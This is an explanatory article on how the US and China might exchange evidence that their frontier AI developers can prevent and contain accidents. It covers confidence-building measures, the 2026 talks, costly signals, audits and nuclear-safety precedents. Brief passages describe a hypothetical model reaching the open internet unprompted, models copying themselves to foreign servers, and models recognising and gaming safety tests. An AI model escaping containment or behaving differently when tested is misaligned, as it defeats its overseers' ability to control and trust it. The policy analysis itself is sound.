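# Reassuring foreign governments about the safety competence of a country's frontier AI developers

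## What does it mean to reassure a rival about safety competence?

Reassurance about safety competence is one country's effort to convince another that its AI developers can foresee, prevent, detect and contain accidents with their systems. The subject is young and borrows from arms control, nuclear power, aviation and laboratory safety, where governments have had to judge whether foreigners they did not supervise were running something dangerous properly. American and Chinese companies build most of the strongest AI systems, so in practice the question mostly concerns those two governments. Private firms hold nearly all the evidence about their developers' competence.

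Suppose a government learns that a developer in a rival country was testing a model on a closed set of machines when the model found a route to the open internet. The model used it for some hours, until an engineer noticed the traffic and shut it down. Nobody had told the model to do this, and nothing outside was damaged. The developer says it has closed the gap. This case is invented, but it is similar to recent news. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) pointed readers to an earlier story about further incidents of unexpected or concerning AI behaviour at OpenAI.

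Foreign officials who read a developer's incident report have to decide whether the developer could stop a worse incident next year, when its model will be better at finding gaps in safeguards. They can learn little about that from one incident, because the engineer who caught it may have been lucky, or the company may monitor its systems closely enough to catch what others would miss.

The company in the example is a frontier AI developer, meaning a company or institute that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. The incident stopped short of a loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. In this case the operators could, once they noticed the problem. The underlying problem was one of alignment, the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Nobody yet knows how to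 do that dependably for advanced systems, so developers also rely on containment, monitoring and shutdown mechanisms.

Frontier AI developers document their safety work. A safety evaluation tests what a model can do, how it behaves, or whether its safeguards hold. A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches set thresholds. With a new model, the developer usually publishes a system card, which reports the tests, known faults and safeguards. Some governments run an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Britain founded the first in November 2023 and has since renamed it the AI Security Institute.

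### Fear of intent and fear of incompetence

A government may fear a rival's intent, meaning that the rival will use AI to attack, spy or coerce. It may also fear the rival's incompetence, meaning that the rival's engineers will let something happen that neither side wanted. A promise of peaceful use addresses only the first fear, even if the other side fully believes it. The developer in the example could have sincerely made such a promise, and its model would still have got out. Deterrence doesn't directly address incompetence either, because a threat of retaliation influences only deliberate choices, and accidents aren't deliberate. At most, the threat gives the rival's leaders a reason to spend more on safety, which helps only if their engineers know what to spend the money on.

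Competence is in one respect the easier subject, because a rival can believably say that it doesn't want to build a runaway system, which would probably hurt its own country before any other. It is harder for the rival to convince others that it can prevent this.

Evidence of competence can also ease one of the two fears while making the other worse. A developer that can make a powerful model do exactly what its operators want has addressed the worry about accidents, but has also shown that its government could have a very dependable weapon. Such evidence will therefore not calm a government whose real worry is intent.

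### How an accident crosses a border

An AI safety failure can reach another country most directly through the internet. A model with open internet access can in principle break into machines anywhere, or copy itself onto rented servers in a third country and continue its task there, in a data centre the developer cannot switch off. Chinese commentary treats this as a practical matter for the two governments. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article on the US-China talks by an account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists escapes and loss of control among the events that both sides would need to know about at once.

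An accident can also affect people abroad through systems that many countries share, such as cloud services, payment networks and widely used software. In July 2024, a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike, which did not involve AI, crashed millions of Windows computers around the world and grounded flights on several continents. An AI system with permission to change code or settings in shared systems could do similar damage, and might keep doing it while people tried to work out the cause.

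An accident can also look like an attack. A government that traces an intrusion to machines in a rival country has to decide, perhaps within hours, whether somebody ordered it. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) points out that an outsider cannot always tell who or what is responsible for a system's strange behaviour. It cites the dispute that followed a 2021 UN report describing a Turkish-made drone in Libya as a lethal autonomous weapon used in combat.

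Their fullest example dates from 1988, when the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 civilians. The ship's Aegis combat system had wrongly identified the airliner as a military aircraft. The system later corrected the error, but the operators stayed with the first reading. The commander of a second American ship nearby had worked out that the plane was civilian, but he trusted the machine over his own judgement and kept quiet. The incident didn't involve an escaped AI, so it is weak evidence about runaway models. It does show how people under pressure, facing an adversary they already distrust, can settle on the hostile explanation and hold to it while better information arrives.

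A government convinced that a rival's developers never lose control of anything will be less ready to believe the rival when it truthfully says that an incident was an accident. Useful reassurance would therefore have to leave room for failure, by showing that accidents are rare and that the developer notices them quickly and admits to them.

### The 2023 list of measures

Confidence-building measures are modest, usually voluntary steps that states take to reduce fear and misunderstanding between them. They became common during the Cold War and include direct telephone lines between capitals, invitations to watch military exercises, and exchanges of data on troop movements. A state can try one without staking its credibility on a treaty, and drop it if it fails.

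Shoker and colleagues' paper came out of a workshop that OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, at the University of California, held to carry this idea over to AI. People from AI companies, government, universities and civil society took part. They proposed these measures:

- crisis hotlines
- incident sharing
- model, transparency and system cards
- content provenance and watermarks, which mark where a text, image or video came from
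- collaborative red teaming, in which people from several organisations try to make a model misbehave
- table-top exercises, in which officials play through an imagined crisis
- sharing of datasets and evaluations

Most later discussion can start from this list, but the participants had a somewhat different problem in mind. They concentrated on human rights abuses, the spread of unconventional weapons, and escalation through misperception. A foreign developer's competence at safety was at most a side question. An outsider can still learn something about how a developer works from each of four measures on the list, which are system cards, incident reports, joint red teaming and shared evaluations. Other measures serve different purposes. A hotline or a table-top exercise helps two governments through a crisis after the developer has already failed, and a watermark shows where a video came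 from.

Shoker and colleagues give one reason to think states could share safety evidence. They argue that research on improving models' performance is largely separate from research on making them safer, so a company can publish its safety tests without revealing how to build a stronger model. They noted that commercial developers were already doing this. The separation is probably less clean in some cases, since a detailed account of how a model escaped its test environment also reveals what the model can do.

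System cards, incident sharing and hotlines all have weaknesses as ways to reassure a rival. Outsiders have trouble checking what a system card reports, and adversaries may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what their models can do. The participants could not settle what counts as an incident, why anyone would want to share reports of one, or how to ensure those reports are accurate. Hotline calls have gone unanswered before. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a call from the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin.

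Countries have more kinds of evidence to offer than they did in 2023. The workshop's list does not include safety frameworks or AI safety institutes, which are now a normal part of the field. A country vouching for its developers today could offer their safety frameworks, evaluation results and system cards, safety staffing figures, the right to test one another's models, independent ratings and audits, and records of incidents and near misses. How much a rival would believe this evidence depends largely on how easily a careless developer could produce the same thing. Two items on the workshop's list, the hotline and incident sharing, have since entered diplomacy.

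### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, jointly credits the first two meetings with producing an agreement to improve communication on AI risks, though the visible work on it took place in September.

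Over the weekend of 12 and 13 September, the heads of three leading American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, called on AI companies to slow down. Anthropic's Dario Amodei also argued that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American national security. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition serve nobody's interest, as Xinhua reported in *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The American warning about safety had come with a warning about China, and the ministry responded to both.

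China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI during a round of trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, said senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in November. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) lists runaway AI agents among the main risks on which the two sides hoped to agree. Both governments had raised the fear of runaway agents, which is a fear of incompetence.

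Trump was less eager. On the day he received Xi, he said that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Xi urged safeguards at the same meeting (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026).

Late on 25 September the White House nevertheless announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, and Beijing confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two statements, which nearly match. The American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and promises the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese one has "in" November. Neither defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*,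 noted at once that nobody knew which events would justify using the channel, a question the 2023 workshop had also left open.

A week later, on 2 October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down cooperation with China while announcing a voluntary accord among the leaders of six big American technology companies. The Chinese side still had quite specific expectations for November. People involved in the negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian that there had been too little time in September and that the details would come at the next session. The article suggested that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to severe loss of control, then decide what each must report and how fast.

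Bessent's statement on 10 November came closest to describing an exchange of evidence about competence. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report, reports that he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This would be a start, but it would provide less evidence than an exchange of results, because each side would learn how the other says it tests models but not how any particular model performed.

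Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the best-attested result on AI concerns weapons. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and to allow no major military action by an autonomous system, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This promise about how AI is used may well reduce the danger of a war that starts by mistake, but neither government can learn from it whether the other country's laboratories can keep a model inside its test environment. In the same interview, Bessent called the American lead in AI the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

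A second reported result is less well supported. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC the two leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" and that they "didn't get into the definition". This is a second-hand account of the interview, and Bessent did not repeat the phrase in the remarks Reuters reported. Even if the account is accurate, it describes a shared sentiment, with no test, threshold or inspection that either side could hold the other to.

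It is unclear whether the officials' dialogue met in November. Gilad Abiri's Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published five days after the summit, still described the next session as set for November and gave no result from it. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, at the summit of the G20 group of large economies. Abiri welcomes the incident channel but notes that it is used only after something has gone wrong. He argues that the natural next topic is what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system.

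## What makes evidence of safe practice believable to a rival?

If American and Chinese officials do begin to exchange evidence about their developers, each side will be reading material from people who want to look competent. An official on the receiving end can ask four questions about any item:

- Is it diagnostic? A competent developer should be much more likely to produce it than an incompetent one.
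- Is it hard to fake? An incompetent developer should not be able to produce the same thing by spending money, writing well or picking its best day.
- Can the receiver check it without relying on the sender's word?
- Can the sender afford to reveal it, or would it give away secrets that a rival could use?

Few pieces of evidence do well on all four. A foreign inspection of a developer's monitoring system might be highly diagnostic, but the inspectors would also learn how to get past the monitors. A published promise to test every new model reveals nothing sensitive, but it is weak evidence because a careless developer can publish the same promise.

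### How far a result should shift belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows what makes a result diagnostic. In words, a government's new belief that a developer is competent equals the chance that the developer is competent and produces the evidence, divided by the total chance of seeing that evidence from a competent or an incompetent developer. In symbols, with C for competent, I for incompetent and E for the evidence:

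P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) ÷ [P(E | C) × P(C) + P(E | I) × P(I)]

P(C) is the government's belief beforehand, called the prior, and P(C | E) is its belief afterwards.

In a hypothetical case, a government thinks there is a 50% chance that a foreign developer is competent. If the developer passes a test that 95% of competent developers and 80% of incompetent ones would pass, Bayes' rule raises that probability only to about 54% (0.475 ÷ 0.875). If the developer instead passes an inspection that 90% of competent developers and 30% of incompetent ones would pass, the probability rises to 75% (0.45 ÷ 0.60). Competent developers are slightly less likely to pass the inspection than the test, so the larger increase comes entirely from the inspection's lower pass rate among incompetent developers.

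The developer could try to make up for an easy test by passing many of them, but it would need to pass seven independent tests to outweigh the one inspection. The tests are seldom independent, since a model that passes one standard test will probably pass a similar one.

Failing the easy test is much more informative than passing it, because a failure cuts belief from 50% to 20%. But developers choose what to publish and have little reason to publish failures.

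A more distrustful government needs more evidence. If it starts out 10% confident that a developer is competent, the same inspection raises its confidence only to 25%, and a second, independent inspection raises it to 50%. It may also dispute the probabilities used in the example. Nobody has a large sample of incompetent frontier developers to test, so the 30% chance that one would pass an inspection would in practice be somebody's judgement. An official who expects the worst can put that chance at 80%, in which case the inspection barely changes their estimate.

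### Choosing which results to show

Suppose an incompetent developer has a 20% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, and a competent developer has a 90% chance. The incompetent developer fails all ten about 11% of the time (0.8 to the tenth power), so about 89% of the time it can show a rival at least one pass. The competent developer is practically certain to have one. If a government starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a developer is competent, and the developer shows it a single pass of the developer's choosing, the government should raise its estimate only to about 53%.

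If the two sides had named that one test beforehand and the developer had then passed it, the rival's belief that the developer was competent should have risen to about 82%. The certificate would look the same whether the test was named beforehand or picked afterwards. Agreeing on the tests in advance makes the evidence more believable because the sender can no longer choose which results to show. Agreeing to report all ten results works even better, because an incompetent developer would pass eight or more only about once in 13,000 tries, while a competent one would do so 93% of the time.

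A list of tests is not enough on its own. If a developer can take one test ten times and report only its best attempt, its chance returns to 89%, provided the attempts are independent. The same is true if it tries ten versions of a model and submits the best one. The two sides would also have to agree on which model the testers examine, how many attempts count, and how to score them, and agree that the report must include failures.

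Naming the tests early gives cheats a new chance to prepare for them. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut emissions only during the test. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the "Volkswagen problem" of making AI safety evaluations proof against deception. The two governments could reduce this risk by agreeing on the subject, scoring and reporting rules while the testers keep the questions secret, though a model may also recognise a test without its developer's help.

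### Checking the sender's claims

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and a large group of co-authors proposed grading audits by how much a company could still hide from the auditor. That same month, Kahn (2026) reported the launch of Brundage's institute, AVERI, in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*.

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a few weeks of testing, mostly from outside the company, would find glaring faults, but the auditors would take most of the company's statements on trust and would miss deliberate concealment. Auditors who spend months inside the company, with access to internal records and staff interviews, can catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results. To rule out determined deception, auditors would need several independent teams, surprise inspections,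 and logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. Brundage and colleagues call this level "treaty-grade" and think the United States and China may need it to verify each other's safety standards. In January 2026 they judged it not yet feasible, but thought it might be ready by late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

This is less discouraging for safety competence than for arms control. A government that fears carelessness mostly wants to know about negligence and gaps between policy and practice, which the months-long audit can find. But such an audit assumes the company isn't lying, and a rival government may well refuse to assume that.

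The foreign government also has to consider AI projects that the audit doesn't cover. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a government checking a claim about a rival's AI must believe both that the systems it knows of are as described and that no other highly capable systems exist. Confirming the second might require tracking large amounts of computing power across a whole country. Their subject is military restraint, but the same difficulty applies to safety competence, since an excellent audit of one laboratory is no evidence about a secret project with lower standards.

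### Costly signals

Economists and political scientists have spent decades studying the related problem of when to believe someone who has a motive to exaggerate. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considers an employer who can observe an applicant's education but not their ability. Education separates able applicants from the rest only if the able ones can get it with less money, time or effort.

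His example has two kinds of worker, worth 1 and 2 to the employer. Getting y units of education costs the less able worker y and the more able worker y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a required level and 1 to everyone else, so either worker gains 1 in pay by reaching it. That gain exceeds the less able worker's cost only if the required level is below 1, and the more able worker's cost only if it is below 2. If the requirement is between 1 and 2, only the more able workers will meet it. If education cost both the same, both would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from a diploma.

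The effort a safety measure takes matters less to a foreign government than how much more effort it would have taken a careless developer. A live drill, in which a developer shuts down a misbehaving model in front of foreign observers, might take a well-prepared company a day, but an unprepared company would first have to build the controls and train the staff.

Written evidence once had some of the same quality, because only people who understood a system could write a long, coherent account of its risks. Language models have made such accounts easy to produce. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses data from the job site Freelancer.com to study how this disrupts hiring in markets that had relied on writing as a sign of quality. Polished safety documents have probably lost value as evidence in the same way. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the word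 "fakeability" for how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it stands for.

The standard account in international relations began with two kinds of costly signal, which Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, called tying hands and sinking costs. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, distinguished signals by when the sender incurs the cost and by whether the cost depends on what the sender does later, which gives four kinds. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied all four to AI.

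| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Examples in AI from CSET |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does later | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Over time, whatever it does later | Sustained verification of AI systems, accounting for the use of chips in data centres |
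| Reducible costs | At once, but its later conduct can win some of the cost back | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

Quek tested the four kinds of costly signal in controlled experiments. All four made the sender more credible when the cost was high, and only reducible costs did so when it was low. These experiments can't reproduce the stakes between two nuclear powers, but they give reason to doubt that low-cost gestures will convince a rival.

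CSET argues for costly signals on the grounds that governments are likely to misread one another's AI programmes, and that private companies, whose interests may differ from their government's, lead much of the work. Its report covers signals about military AI, AI that respects democratic values, and the release of language models. It recommends that officials practise reading such signals in table-top exercises with allies and competitors. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* also warns that companies may count costs differently from governments, and that openness can conflict with privacy and security.

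The report's main limitation here is that it is about intentions, as its title indicates, and a costly act can prove goodwill without proving skill. Spence notes in a footnote that the cost of a signal may track one kind of ability and not another. For example, Anthropic held back its Claude chatbot early on until another company had released a comparable product, which CSET's study of language models counts as an installment cost. The delay was evidence of patience, but hardly evidence that Anthropic could control a dangerous model, since an incompetent company could have waited just as long.

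A later case offers more mixed evidence. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that on 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, and offered the model only to selected partners because its hacking abilities were so advanced. Holding the model back showed restraint. It is also some evidence of competent testing, since the company had to discover those abilities before it could act on them, but it is not evidence that the company could contain the model.

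Patell and Guest also object that an aggressive country can mimic a peaceful one. They imagine a country on the way to overwhelming power through AI that wants to persuade its rivals not to attack first. An aggressive country gains even more from delay than a peaceful one, so it is willing to accept any unrecoverable loss that the peaceful one would accept. Signals also soon become unreliable because leaders and their aims change. Competence changes too, as experienced staff leave and controls that worked on old models become inadequate for new ones.

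Tying hands works less well for signaling competence than for signaling intent. A public pledge is credible because a sender who expects to break it will be reluctant to make it. A country that plans to attack presumably knows that it does, but a careless developer may sincerely believe that it is careful, and will then stake its reputation on never losing control of a model. Companies can also rewrite their pledges. AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, as saying that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety".

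Reducible costs look the most promising of the four for showing skill. A developer that spends heavily on tools for seeing inside its models recovers the money only if its engineers can use those tools to find faults, so the investment should cost a competent developer less in the end. An outsider would still have to see the faults the engineers found.

### What a rival reads into silence

A well-known argument in economics holds that a sender with good news does worse by keeping quiet. Imagine five developers whose safety scores run from 1 to 5. Each can prove its score for free, and everyone knows that each has one. If all keep quiet, outsiders assume the average, 3, so the developers with 4 and 5 publish. The average of the remaining three is 2, so the developer with 3 publishes too. The average then falls to 1.5, and the developer with 2 publishes. Only the developer with 1 stays silent,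 and outsiders can infer its score.

The argument holds only if disclosure has no downside for the developer, outsiders can check what is disclosed, and they know the developer has the information. Frontier AI often meets none of these conditions. A company may never have run the test, publishing the results may reveal what its model can do, or its government may forbid publication.

A rival can use Bayes' rule to update on a developer's silence about a test, just as it can on a test result. Suppose 80% of incompetent developers would keep quiet about it, but only 5% of competent ones would. A rival that was 50% confident that a developer was competent would then drop to about 6% if the developer kept quiet. If secrecy rules meant that 60% of competent developers would keep quiet too, the rival's confidence would drop only to about 43%.

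That innocent reading helps only if the rival accepts it, and Iraq is the standard example of a case where the rival did not. According to Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. It obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use their findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies nevertheless concluded in 2002, the year before the invasion, that the programmes were continuing. They relied almost entirely on presumption. Because Iraq had hidden weapons work before, the absence of direct evidence did not surprise them.

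A developer can make its silence less suspicious by announcing beforehand which subjects it will never discuss, and keeping to that even when the news is good. If it publishes its results on hacking after a good year but cites secrecy after a bad one, a rival can infer that silence means bad results.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

Iraq is one case in Coe and Vaynman's broader theory of why states so rarely agree to limit arms, even though an arms race costs both sides money they could save. They argue that fear of secret cheating can't fully explain this, because a state could let inspectors in.

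In their model one state might arm, and another monitors it. The more open the first state is, the likelier the second is to detect cheating. Openness has to reach some minimum before the monitoring state can rely on a deal. But inspectors also learn things that would be useful in a war, such as where a base is weak, and above some maximum the monitoring state would do better to exploit that knowledge than to honour the deal. Writing τ for the level of openness, a deal is possible only if

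τ(min) ≤ τ ≤ τ(max)

When the least inspection one state needs is more than the most the other will accept, no amount of inspection will satisfy both. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, there would be no upper limit, and in the model the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

The trade-off is severe when the banned activity is small, quick or similar to civilian work, because inspectors then have to look closely and often. It is also severe when the places they visit contain other secrets. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France would not accept arms limits without inspections. The most successful agreements of the period covered only the building of large warships, which governments could count through espionage. Most American and Soviet agreements likewise dealt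 with weapons that each side could watch from a distance. The two countries accepted inspections in the few cases where they judged the risk to be mild, eventually including the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles.

The theory applies to exchanges of AI safety evidence only by analogy, because these exchanges don't limit anything, but the analogy is close. Software is easy to copy and hide, and a developer keeps its safety records close to its most valuable secrets. Inspectors who want to know whether a lab could stop a runaway model may need to see the lab's alarms, its logs and possibly the model, and their government could use the same visit to plan a theft.

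Wallin and Reddie (2023), in *Time to Act*, are more hopeful. Like Shoker and colleagues, they think governments can share safety tests without revealing how they built their systems. They add that this is feasible because engineers can often apply a method for testing one neural network to another. They also note that the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged technical data about nuclear test sites and missiles. Sharing only methods, as in the exchange of best practices that Bessent expected, would still leave out the test results.

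Demonstrating competence may in one way require less openness than demonstrating disarmament. Inspectors enforcing a weapons ban have to satisfy themselves that there are no weapons anywhere, whereas visitors could learn a good deal about how a company works from one unannounced shutdown drill at a site of their choice.

### Brundage's case for signalling benign development

Brundage brought many of these problems together in an essay from before the 2024 American presidential election. In it Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, calls a developer benign if it poses no significant danger to third parties. Outsiders should be highly confident that:

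- it will not cause a catastrophe by accident, help others to cause one, or let thieves take technology that could cause one
- its statements about evaluating and reducing risks are complete and accurate
- its statements about how people use its technology, and about the limits on that use, are complete and accurate
- it is not planning deliberate harm, and any change of plan would show early enough for others to act

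He argues that such confidence would let developers and armies be more careful, because without it they will cut corners on safety for fear of falling behind others who do the same. He thinks it is hard to establish because AI has so many uses and because proving safe practice may expose secrets.

His plan begins with working out which information would convince outsiders without revealing too many secrets. Governments would track large stocks of computing power so that nobody could run a big project unseen. They would combine intelligence gathering, inspections and regulation with a new international scheme that pays whistleblowers for exposing false claims, such as those of a laboratory that shows its auditors a carefully chosen model. He also wants more research and some prominent trials.

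Brundage concedes that an army may prefer to look dangerous, and that proving good behaviour may mean giving up freedom of action. Another difficulty is that his definition combines competence with intent. Evidence about one may not bear on the other, so a developer judged "not benign" would not know which of the two was in doubt. A government would probably call it spying if its engineers took foreign money to report on a secret data centre. And if developers cut corners mainly because the prize for coming first is so large, learning that a rival is being careful may encourage them to overtake it.

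Patell and Guest offer one reason to try to reassure a rival anyway. A government that is unsure how dangerous another country's AI will be may need only enough reassurance to keep it from doing something drastic.

Brundage models his trials of methods for judging AI developers on the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists tested whether they could detect underground nuclear explosions. Those scientists were measuring a physical event and could compare their readings with a blast they knew had taken place. A trial for AI would need some equivalent, such as faults that one side plants in a test system to see whether the other side's inspectors find them.

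## What did states learn from checking each other's nuclear and aviation safety?

The scientists in the Joint Verification Experiment only had to measure an explosion. Nuclear powers have also tried to help a rival keep its weapons from going off by accident, which is closer to AI safety. Companies and governments responsible for nuclear power stations and airlines have gone further and let foreigners check their work every few years.

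### Locks for a rival's nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents anyone without the code, such as a thief or a rogue officer, from arming a nuclear weapon. The first American locks, in the early 1960s, were fairly simple electromechanical devices. Later ones are built deep into the warhead's electrical system and can disable the weapon after a few wrong guesses.

A country is safer when its enemies also have such locks on their nuclear weapons, because a stolen or mistakenly launched warhead could hit anyone. Yet the United States has shared this kind of technology with some nuclear powers and withheld it from others. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, tries to explain why. American officials had reason to fear giving away secrets, and to fear making a rival bolder by making its weapons easier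 to control, both when they shared the technology and when they withheld it, so these fears alone don't explain the difference.

Ding's explanation is based on the complexity of the technology. Once another country's engineers know that a simple safety device exists and what it is for, they can build their own. A complex device also requires tacit knowledge, the know-how that engineers pick up through practice and can't fully write down. To share this knowledge, engineers from both countries have to work together for years and discuss the details of their own systems, which they will do only if they trust one another.

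He tests the theory on four American decisions. In the Soviet case (1961–63), sharing the idea of the new locks was enough, because Soviet engineers could use it without discussing warheads with Americans. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech in December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis.

By the 1990s the locks were far more complex. The United States did not share them with China (1990–99), whose weapons scientists had only recently come to know their American counterparts. It did not share them with Pakistan (1998–2003) either, but offered simpler help, such as training and equipment for guarding nuclear sites. Cooperation on complex technology did succeed with Russia (1994–2007). American and Russian weapons laboratories had been working together since the early 1990s, and in December 1994 their governments signed the Warhead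 Safety and Security Exchange agreement. Under it, scientists discussed how to protect warheads and prevent accidents. They agreed on security rules in advance and mostly discussed methods and general techniques, not the designs of particular weapons.

A government offered such a lock has good reasons to be wary. The supplier might have hidden something in it. Pakistani officials, for example, suspected that an American lock could contain a secret switch for turning their weapons off. Fitting a modern lock also means discussing how the weapon arms and where its present safeguards are weak, which an enemy would want to know. The supplier has a similar worry, because explaining the lock reveals something about its own warheads.

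With four cases, Ding can show that his theory is plausible and trace how particular decisions came about, but he can't separate the effects of trust and complexity from everything else that differed between the countries. Only the Russian case combines complex technology with close ties between engineers, and Russia in the 1990s was also poor, in turmoil and receiving American aid. The United States was the supplier each time, so the cases are little help in predicting what China would do in that position. Trust is also hard to measure separately from the cooperation it is supposed to explain. Finally, the study is about when countries help each other, and a government may help a rival because it thinks the rival is careless, so help is not evidence of confidence in the rival's competence.

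### American and Chinese weapons laboratories

In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls decades of contact that he helped build, first as director of Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In his account, the two countries' scientists were more willing to trust one another than their governments were.

Chinese physicists toured Los Alamos in 1978 and saw only unclassified research. In 1982 its former director, Harold Agnew, became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. His hosts let him take rock samples home and asked for American help with permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Agnew passed the request to Washington, but the Department of Energy refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade such help. Agnew thought the refusal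 was very short-sighted. By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues suspected that China had obtained help with the locks from Russia.

The 1994 contacts produced evidence about Chinese nuclear safety, much of it bad. Hecker found nuclear safety and security practices "lax or non-existent" at a civilian institute in Beijing. His team concluded from talks with weapons scientists that China kept its warheads safe mainly through operating rules. The warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, meaning that they could produce a significant nuclear yield if their explosive accidentally went off at a single point. Countries fear exposing this sort of weakness. Hecker used the finding to argue in Washington for more cooperation, though another official might simply have found it alarming.

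Other visits were less informative. In October 1994 Hecker and four colleagues went to the headquarters of China's weapons programme in Mianyang. The organisation appeared to regulate and inspect itself, and the visitors saw nothing that made them doubt its claim to a good safety record. That same week, without their knowledge, the organisation exploded a nuclear device at Lop Nur to help develop more advanced warheads. Visitors who did not learn of a nuclear test could probably also miss a poor accident record.

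The US government allowed a formal exchange programme but worried about Chinese spying. Six American government bodies supervised the programme, and the State Department at first limited it to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and protecting nuclear material. Only about 100 of the roughly 20,000 people in the Chinese weapons organisation worked on protecting material and related tasks, Hecker later learned, so the American scientists lost touch with most of the people they had wanted to work with. Joint projects still began in 1997, and in June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing demonstrating a complete system for guarding and tracking nuclear material.

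The programme collapsed the following year. A congressional committee led by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen American warhead designs, and newspaper stories cast suspicion on Los Alamos. The Chinese government broke off contact with the Energy Department's laboratories. A separate American panel agreed that China had obtained classified design information by spying, but said that laboratory contacts could be valuable for safety and advised against simply discarding them. Hecker, who had run Los Alamos, stresses that nobody has proved the accusations against it.

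Attempts to restart the exchange failed over the wording of a letter. In 2004 General Qian Shaojun, who was in charge of Chinese nuclear weapons research, wanted a senior American official to state in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Bush administration officials could accept "legal", but after the Cox report they would not sign "beneficial". Qian wouldn't give way, partly because the report had led many Chinese people to believe that their own weapons pioneers had merely copied stolen designs.

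Cooperation at civilian sites lasted longer and did more good. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved protection of radioactive material at 11 Chinese facilities, and in 2016 they opened a nuclear security training centre near Beijing. Hecker has visited China about 40 times since 1994 and reports that safety and security practices have changed dramatically. His account is good evidence by the field's standards, because he was willing to report bad news at the start and could compare what he saw over three decades. He is less sure how much the weapons complex improved, because he lost his direct contacts there.

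Official cooperation on civilian nuclear security has since broken down too. NTI (2026), an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, blames strategic competition. NTI now maintains an unofficial dialogue between experts, who met at the same training centre in July 2026.

Hecker's account supports part of Ding's theory. Personal ties between scientists got Americans into places that no Western visitor had seen. But those ties were strongest in the weapons programme, where politics destroyed the cooperation. The civilian programme survived under closer government control. Trust between engineers at American and Chinese AI companies would be just as vulnerable to a spying scandal.

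### Peer review at nuclear power stations

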